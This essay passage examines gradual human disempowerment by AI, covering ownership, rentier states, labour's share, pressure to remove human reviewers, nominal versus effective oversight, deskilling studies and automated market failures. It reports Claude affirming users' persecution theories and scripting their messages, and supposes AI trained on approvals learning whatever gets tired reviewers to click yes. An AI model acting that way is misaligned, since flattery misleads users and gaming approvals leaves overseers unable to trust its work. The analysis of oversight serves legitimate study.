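Human owners could lose their position during rapid growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Savers today could also miss the fastest growth, since they often can't buy shares in a young company until it goes public. But the aristocrats lost to other people, and the rules that keep ordinary savers out of private companies favour people who are allowed in and can afford good advice, not AI systems. Any particular group of owners therefore has reason to worry, but the example doesn't show that human owners as a whole would lose.

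Owners can also keep a title after losing the power that went with it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King has no say in how the government spends the taxes it collects. Similarly, AI-run firms might earn income in the name of shareholders who cannot influence what the firms do. Index fund investors are already partly in this position.

However, the history of the monarchy also counts against the idea of a quiet loss of control. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before Parliament secured its position, and later monarchs remembered this. Some rulers gave up power because writers persuaded them, but most had rivals who wanted it and could threaten them. For shareholders to lose control in a similar way, someone or something would have to take it from them, as Parliament did from the monarchs. Managers could, in which case people would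 still be in charge. Software could too, but only if it resisted its owners' instructions or its owners could no longer give any.

Owners already depend on courts and police to protect their property, and automation would make it far more damaging if that protection failed. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if she loses her shares. Automation might also make such a failure more likely, if owners no longer had any labour to withhold and the government no longer needed human police officers.

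Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Lawmakers could forbid this, at least on paper. More subtly, people might keep every legal right over their companies but be unable to follow what the companies do, because markets move too fast and the records are too complicated to read. Owners could still sell their shares or dismiss the managers, but they wouldn't know when they should.

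### Whether loyal AI would warn its owners

The obvious remedy for that owner is an AI adviser that reads the records and explains them honestly. Critics of the argument rely heavily on this remedy, as Critch's opponents did when discussing his automated firms.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions isn't enough, because a society can drift even while every system in it follows its instructions. For example, each of the two lenders in the previous section could have an honest adviser. Each adviser would explain that dropping human review is bad for both firms, but that its own client should drop it anyway. This advice would help the managers understand the problem, but to solve it they need a way to bind each other to keeping human review.

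It is also unclear whom an institution's AI would serve. Suppose a government runs its tax office with AI. If the system serves the office as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it obeys the president personally, the country has moved some way towards a dictatorship, which many officials and citizens would resist. If it serves the public, someone has to decide what the public wants.

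Ministers could presumably notice that they were becoming a formality and change the system's instructions. Defenders of the argument reply that powerful people might accept the loss knowingly. A business owner might agree to give AI full control of her company after her death in return for being very rich until then. Anyone who refused such bargains would fall behind those who accepted them. Even leaders who wanted to refuse together would have to agree on how much each would give up.

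This reply is plausible, but it describes a different way of losing control. Leaders who make such bargains are in control when they make them, and ordinary citizens have lost control to those leaders before anyone loses it to a machine. If AI is fully loyal, then, control by a few people seems more likely than control by nobody. The gradual process is more plausible if AI is loyal enough for people to keep trusting it but doesn't reliably tell them about things they would object to.

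### Taxing the machines, and the lesson of oil

People who own no shares could still benefit through taxes. If the government in the toy economy taxed the 820 at 40% and gave the money to citizens to spend freely, citizens would direct 508 out of 1,000, or 51% instead of 18%.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that taxes wages depends on its citizens' productivity and cooperation. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid its citizens an income, it would no longer depend on either, and its citizens would depend on the government. It could cut an unpopular group's payments, and going on strike wouldn't help the group if nobody needed its work.

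Their evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from abroad, such as from oil sales, rather than from taxing their own people. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described such states in the Arab world in 1987. On this account, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal. Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and cheap fuel, but little say in who governs. This looks very much like a fairly comfortable form of relative disempowerment.

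It is less clear that oil caused this. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases starting before they had discovered oil, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. But Norway's governments kept taxing wages, so it is a poor test of what happens when a state stops needing taxpayers.

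Oil states are an imperfect comparison for AI and could understate or overstate the danger. An oil state still needs people to be its soldiers, clerks and police officers, which limits how badly it can treat them. A highly automated state might not need them. But most rich democracies would enter an AI boom with old parliaments, independent courts and voters who are used to having a say, which many oil states lacked. Kulveit and colleagues offer no test that separates these effects. The oil states show that a government can be generous to people who have little power over it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would become that kind of government.

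States have also served people whose work they didn't need. Rich democracies pay pensions to the retired and care for people too disabled to work. The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, although it was profitable and its victims couldn't vote. Conviction clearly played a part in such decisions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old, and that reformers had influence because their society depended on people like them. These points are true, but they make the theory hard to refute, because with enough searching almost any decent act by a state can be traced to somebody's usefulness.

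It is more defensible to say that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and partly because of votes, law, habit and sympathy. If that need disappeared, people would have to rely more on the other four. It is uncertain whether those would be enough, and no state has yet been in that situation.

### What has happened to labour's share

If institutions were coming to need people less, we would expect pay to shrink as a share of national income, as it has in the United States. Labour's share of nonfarm business income peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A different measure, the share of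 pay and benefits in all domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

These figures aren't directly comparable with each other or with Kulveit and colleagues' 60%, because they cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently. But the long fall within a single series casts doubt on the idea that labour's share is remarkably stable.

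The fall in labour's share is poor evidence about AI because most of it happened before generative AI could have had any effect. In the series that Phillips describes, the share had mostly been between about 54% and 57% since 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT, so at least nine of the 12.5 percentage points had already been lost. According to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), economists disagree about how much weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how businesses record their income each contributed to the long decline.

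Labour's share is also an imperfect measure of human influence. When wages fall and dividends rise by the same amount, the money moves from one group of people to another, often richer, group. If people owned every machine and did no work, labour's share would be zero, but human owners would receive all the income. A falling share can still show that workers have less influence through the ability to withhold their labour, which is the implicit influence that matters most to people who own little.

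Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made a similar distinction in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He thought AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and saw some evidence that it was adding jobs. If AI companies keep competing, the technology could become cheap and help small businesses. If a few of them dominate, more of the gains could go to their owners, and labour's share of income could keep falling. He offered these as possibilities to prepare for and said nobody knew how widely people would share the benefits.

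### What firms have done with AI

Studies of individual firms bear more directly on the claim that competition forces employers to remove people. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing during roughly the first three years after ChatGPT's release. They interviewed managers, workers and the technical staff who built the AI tools. Across these firms, workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. For example, some customer service staff monitored a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves.

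How much influence that leaves people depends on the job. Armstrong and Shah compare the new jobs with older kinds of supervision, which range from running a nuclear plant to minding a factory machine. Some of the new jobs are tedious and consist of checking what the AI has written, while others require people to interpret information and solve problems. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. The most successful projects often relied on advice from people who knew the work well, so these firms still needed their experts.

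Armstrong and Shah also found that firms used the same technology in very different ways, and that employees often had a good deal of freedom in how they used it. They conclude that the effect on jobs is up to employers. This counts against the claim that firms have to hand over control or fail, but it doesn't refute it. The companies were large and were experimenting with a new technology, and the cautious ones may not have had time to lose business to competitors. The tools have also improved a great deal since most of these experiments began. Following the same firms for several more years would help show whether those that kept closer human supervision lost customers.

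The more recent *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 businesses using the company's model, Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. As Anthropic's customers, these businesses are probably keener on AI than most. Still, the pattern fits Barr's remark that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. It also suggests that layoffs are a poor measure of displacement, because they don't include jobs that were never advertised. If firms hire fewer beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people able to supervise the software, which would fit Kulveit and colleagues' example of self-fulfilling expectations.

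Cost also limits how fast firms replace people. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that employers will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, not merely because it has been shown to do the job. On this view, competition can protect a worker for some time after AI is able to do her work, but only until AI becomes cheaper than she is.

Forecasts for the next few years go well beyond these findings. MIT researchers quoted in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) expect that by 2029 AI could complete most of the tasks they study at a minimally sufficient quality 80–95% of the time. Even if they are right, that would not amount to replacing most workers. A system that succeeds nine times in ten will get through ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. In *An Economic Perspective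 on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warns that the gains from AI could concentrate power around the world and undermine political institutions, though he describes all current predictions of this kind as informed speculation.

A few good years for workers would not settle whether institutions serve people only while they need them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over one task after another until none is left. Wages rise at first, because machines make people more productive at the tasks that still require them. Later, workers compete for too few remaining tasks, and wages collapse before automation is complete. In this model, wages can therefore be rising even when the economy will soon no longer need workers.

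## Why people hand decisions to AI and what it does to them

People hand decisions to AI largely for the same reasons they hand them to doctors and taxi drivers, which are that it saves effort and often gives a better result. They usually start by asking for advice. A driver, for example, looks at the route her app suggests and decides whether to take it. After a few months of good advice, checking it feels like a waste of time, and if the software can also act on the advice, she may see little reason not to let it. In the early 2010s, writers on AI were already arguing about this step from advising to acting.

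### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of AI systems with their own goals. He thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both first use their data to calculate which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

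The difference between a tool and an agent matters when the action that scores best is terrible. Suppose someone wants to prevent human suffering, and the software proposes two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. With a tool, she reads both plans and rejects the first, but an agent may carry out the first before she knows about it.

*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* recounts Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't drive the car. He thought people should expect general AI to work this way by default. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that such a tool would be far from trivial to build, and that it wasn't obvious developers would or should build one.

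A tool protects its user only if she can judge what it recommends. If she approves every plan because the plans are too long to read, the tool is in practice an agent acting on its own, and her approval only delays it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents because they would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable. A tool has to wait for a person, which makes it slower, and too slow to compete in a business such as high-speed trading. It may also learn less, because it only has the data it is given, while an agent can choose what to read next or run a program to see whether it fails. If Gwern is right, agents will spread even if nobody wants them for their own sake.

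In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that highly capable AI must resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. He described a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a chip or checking an existing design. Together they could do whatever a general intelligence could, including developing new services, without any of them having long-term aims. People would decide which services to combine and for what purpose.

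Karnofsky, Gwern and Drexler each got something right. Developers first trained large models mainly to predict text, and the chatbots they built from these models were close to Karnofsky's tools. They then gave the models access to other software and trained them to finish tasks, as Gwern would have expected. Companies did this because their customers wanted it and it made business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about AI. Many agents do have bounded tasks, as in Drexler's picture, but the same general model often does the translating, designing and checking.

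### The pressure to delegate

The case that competition will push people out of decisions rests on four premises.

1. When AI works much faster than people, whoever has to approve its work becomes the slowest step.
2. Removing that step saves time or money.
3. If rivals remove it, a firm that keeps it loses business, as in the prisoner's dilemma between the two lenders.
4. Each removal is small and pays for itself, so nobody ever has to decide to take people out altogether.

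Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in one minute and a lawyer takes nine minutes to approve it. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1. Removing the lawyer makes the process 10 times faster with the original AI and 91 times faster with the improved one. As the AI gets faster, firms have more to gain by dropping the lawyer, even if her advice is as good as ever.

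The second premise often fails, because mistakes cost money too. Review is worth paying for if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Those losses depend on how often the AI makes mistakes, what share of them the reviewer catches, and how much each one costs the firm. If reviewing a case costs $5, the reviewer catches half the mistakes, and a mistake costs $1,000, the firm should keep her when the AI gets more than 1% of cases wrong.

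Liability determines how much of the damage the firm pays for. If its customers can't sue and it bears only a tenth of the damage, it will drop review unless the AI gets more than 10% of cases wrong. Courts can therefore keep people involved by holding firms liable, without ordering them to review cases. But even a fully liable firm will drop review once the error rate falls below 1%, and on these figures it would be right to. If its reviewers get careless and catch only one mistake in ten, it will drop review sooner, once the error rate falls below 5%.

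Checking AI's work can also use up the time that delegation saves. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), which draws on software developers' accounts of working with AI, found large gains in output. But where teams lacked good tests and other safeguards, extra review and defects found late often cancelled out those gains. This should make a careful firm slower to delegate, though a less careful one may stop checking instead.

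Regulation can defeat the third premise, because if no firm may remove its human reviewers, no firm can lose customers to a rival that does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override the system. But regulators can more easily enforce a rule that a reviewer must be present than a rule that she must pay attention.

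The pressure is therefore strongest where checking takes a lot of time or money, no law requires it, and mistakes do little harm or fall on other people. Much software fits this description, because programmers can test it automatically and undo many of their mistakes, and they already delegate a great deal of the work to AI. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on the company's securities filing. Anthropic also estimated, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

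These shares measure who wrote the code or led the work, not who decided what it was for. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, but each of them now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend all day writing would have to read 45 times as fast as she wrote to look at everything once. People read faster than they write, and some code needs little attention, but it seems unlikely that anyone reads all of it closely. The engineers' control must come more and more from choosing what to build, testing it, and undoing it when it goes wrong. An AI company is also an unusual employer, with staff who know the model well and strong reasons to use it.

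### Who really has the final say

A person has nominal control if the rules let her approve, change or stop what an AI does. She has effective control if she would use that power when it mattered. To do so, she needs enough information, time and skill to recognise a mistake, and she has to be free to say no. One way to tell the difference is to imagine replacing her with someone who approves everything and ask which outcomes would change.

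In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physician oversight decreases in stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

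For the first 100 patients, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. From the 101st patient to the 500th, she can only correct it after the patient gets it, which is probably good enough for most acne creams. Once she checks only samples, she never sees most patients' prescriptions. She can still control the system as a whole, because she can notice that it is getting worse and somebody can switch it off. This can be effective, but it doesn't help a patient whose bad prescription wasn't in the sample.

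The early stages can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 patients will be affected. If it does so with one in 1,000, there will probably be no such mistake among the first 500. If doctors find no mistakes in 500 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne cream but not for a drug that could kill someone. These figures assume that the doctor catches every mistake, but a doctor who has just approved 90 sensible prescriptions may not read the next one very carefully.

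Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Starting a treatment is a bigger decision than renewing one, so the move from renewing to starting looks like the step-by-step removal described in the fourth premise. But a state chose each step in public and set conditions on it, so it also looks like collective control.

A graver dispute concerns the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

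Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

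All these accounts could be true. Software can pass on an outdated record without malfunctioning, and a human can make the final decision by accepting that record. Amodei's statement describes nominal control. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, that person exercised judgment but couldn't stop the strike.

Outsiders can't tell from the pace of the strikes whether people really reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is far too fast for one officer, but fifty teams working in parallel would have had over an hour for each target. To judge how effective human control was, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what they saw, and how many targets they rejected. Armies also made such mistakes before they had this software. The United States blamed outdated maps for its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

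### What people ask Claude to decide for them

People also hand over decisions about their own lives, usually without institutional oversight. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from December 12 to 19, 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment.

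Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell her that the forest is only scrub. It might pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come before nature. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but have the AI write a public comment that doesn't express her view.

A small Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone values or does next, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, they found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted, such as someone acting on a false belief. In another 0.018%, they found signs that someone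 had acted against their own values.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some people had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, word for word, and tell them when to send it. Others shared theories that someone was persecuting them, and Claude told them they were right. A few people who had sent messages Claude had written regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

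The exact rates deserve little weight. Sharma and colleagues point out that they probably missed many cases, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the rates could also be too high, because even a few false alarms matter when severe cases are this rare. If the model mistakenly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In checks, over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The contrast between subjects is more reliable, because it is too large for modest errors to explain.

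People who rated these conversations tended to like them. Approval was above average when the potential for harm was moderate or severe and when people had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their values. This is probably because people can regret sending a message but don't know when they have been misled. A company that trained its model to earn good ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that scores answers by how well they match human preferences. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change the share of disempowering ones, so this kind of training didn't correct the problem.

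By this definition, asking for advice isn't disempowering, and neither is deferring to it if it serves the person's own aims, as when a patient follows her doctor's advice. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, a skill matters if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

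### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

A programmer who supervises an AI needs to be able to tell when its code is wrong. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire such skills while working with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as possible. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

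The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. The effect is large, about 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

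The averages don't show how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people into six groups.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
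| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who relied on it most may already have been weaker programmers.

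Delegating to AI can be hard to resist. In an early trial run by Shen and Tamkin, about 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second trial with stricter warnings.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with AI and 26 without it. The AI group finished faster, in 16 minutes against 24, but did worse on quizzes both immediately and later. At the later quiz, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the other group. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in reading comprehension. People who had lost access to AI solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it, and they gave up on more of them.

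Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. The group that had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead.

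Differences between the tasks help explain the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and both groups studied for about the same time. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. Only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. Their essays were better than average at first, but no better a week later, when they had to write without AI. Shen and Tamkin had told people to hurry, and the programming students saved a third of their time by learning less. Most jobs are probably more like the programming tasks, since employers pay for finished work.

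What people learn from using AI also depends on their skill. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which senior patent lawyers wrote better without AI after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Perhaps the seniors already knew enough to learn from its drafts. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which combines 23 studies of programming, found no significant effect on learning. Its best estimate was a small benefit, but the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a moderate gain. So AI doesn't reliably make people learn less, but those who have it do their thinking for them probably do learn less, and pressure to work quickly encourages people to use it that way.

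### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Someone who already has a skill might lose it through disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. In the later period, the clinics used AI only on some days.

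Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average, so it is hard to believe that they forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the drop, they may have got used to a machine pointing things out and looked less carefully without it.

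But AI may not have caused the drop. The study compared results over time and was not randomised, and the patients and the season had changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. They found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, though these were too rare for the study to show much. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In October 2026 the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still counted this study as the only direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI.

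A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Once they stopped, they did neither better nor worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

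The two studies only partly conflict. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data rule out a drop as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. A drop of roughly two to five percentage points would fit both studies, although they used different AI systems and counted different kinds of growths. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, which may leave doctors less prepared to work without it than giving it up altogether would. AI may help doctors who are still training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

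### When losing a skill is dangerous

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think these problems are much worse for people who supervise AI agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the machine fails at something difficult.

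Someone who uses an AI agent has to supervise it while doing her own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for her approval. After a while she approves without looking. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, they will reward whatever gets a tired person to click yes, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

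Their argument is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, much of which comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from programmers' descriptions of their own boredom. To show how quickly the ability of people supervising agents declines, a study would have to follow them for months and plant errors for them to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors as a safeguard. They also suggest having people record their own decision before they see the AI's and regularly do the work without the AI.

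They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that AI is changing too fast for people to adapt. Rapid improvement could help, though, by leaving fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while its bored supervisor goes from catching 80% of the errors to catching 20%. Uncaught errors fall slightly, from 1% of cases to 0.8%, but the number she prevents in every 500 cases falls from 20 to one, so she now has almost no effect on the results.

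Many people would accept that trade, and there is some precedent for it. People have given up many skills without regret because the tools that replaced them were dependable. The same may be true of colonoscopy. In a review of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, patients gain overall as long as it is on in more than 43% of examinations.

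*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people who lose technical skills may improve their judgment, because they have more time to practise it. But it offers no sure way to stop people from always delegating the same narrow skill first and losing it as a result.

The reply works best when people can notice a failure without the skill they gave up. A driver can see that her GPS is directing her into a lake, but a programmer who has never learned to find errors can't see the ones in the code she is approving. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors. The reply also works better when somebody else keeps the skill. Sailors can rely on GPS without understanding it because engineers who do understand it keep it working. If most programmers learn their trade by having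 AI write their code, too few people may be left who can tell whether the AI is still dependable.

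## What happens when software agents deal with each other

A programmer can read the code her own agent writes, but once that agent trades or negotiates with other people's agents, the result also depends on software she doesn't own and can't inspect. Even if every agent obeys its principal perfectly, together they may do something that no principal asked for. Critch's production web was an imagined case of this, but automated markets have produced real ones, mostly with software far simpler than today's AI.

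### Speed, coupling and similarity

Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem and respond. If a trader takes ten seconds to do this and her program makes 1,000 trades a second, it will make another 10,000 trades before she stops it. On August 1, 2012, the American firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated old trading code and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its staff were present and had the authority to intervene, but they couldn't find the cause fast enough.

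Coupling means that one system's output triggers another's. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The other's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy it from the first if anyone ordered it. Either rule makes sense alone, but together they raise the price by about 27% each round. Starting from $100, the price would take only about 52 rounds to reach $23.7 million, which is roughly where it peaked. The prices changed about once a day, slowly enough for a person to step in, but nobody was checking them.

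Copies of one model make the same mistakes. Suppose creditworthy people apply to three lenders, each using software that wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the three programs err independently, all three will refuse one applicant in 8,000. If they are copies of one model working from the same data, all three will refuse one in 20. Each lender's error rate is 5% either way, so none would see anything unusual in its own figures. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because correcting it fixes the software at all three lenders.

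### The flash crash

All three mechanisms contributed to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

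Traders were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, the company and its broker used an algorithm instead of having traders manage the sale, and gave it the whole order at once. The algorithm they picked ignored price and time and aimed only to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute.

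This rule assumes that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software holds a contract only briefly, and they soon began passing the contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading made the algorithm sell faster, and it finished the order in about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. The same company had earlier sold as many contracts using several methods that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, an average of at most 250 contracts a minute.

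The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the company's algorithm was still selling. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause had let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and so brought buyers back. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so people controlled the market here mainly by having decided in advance when trading should pause.

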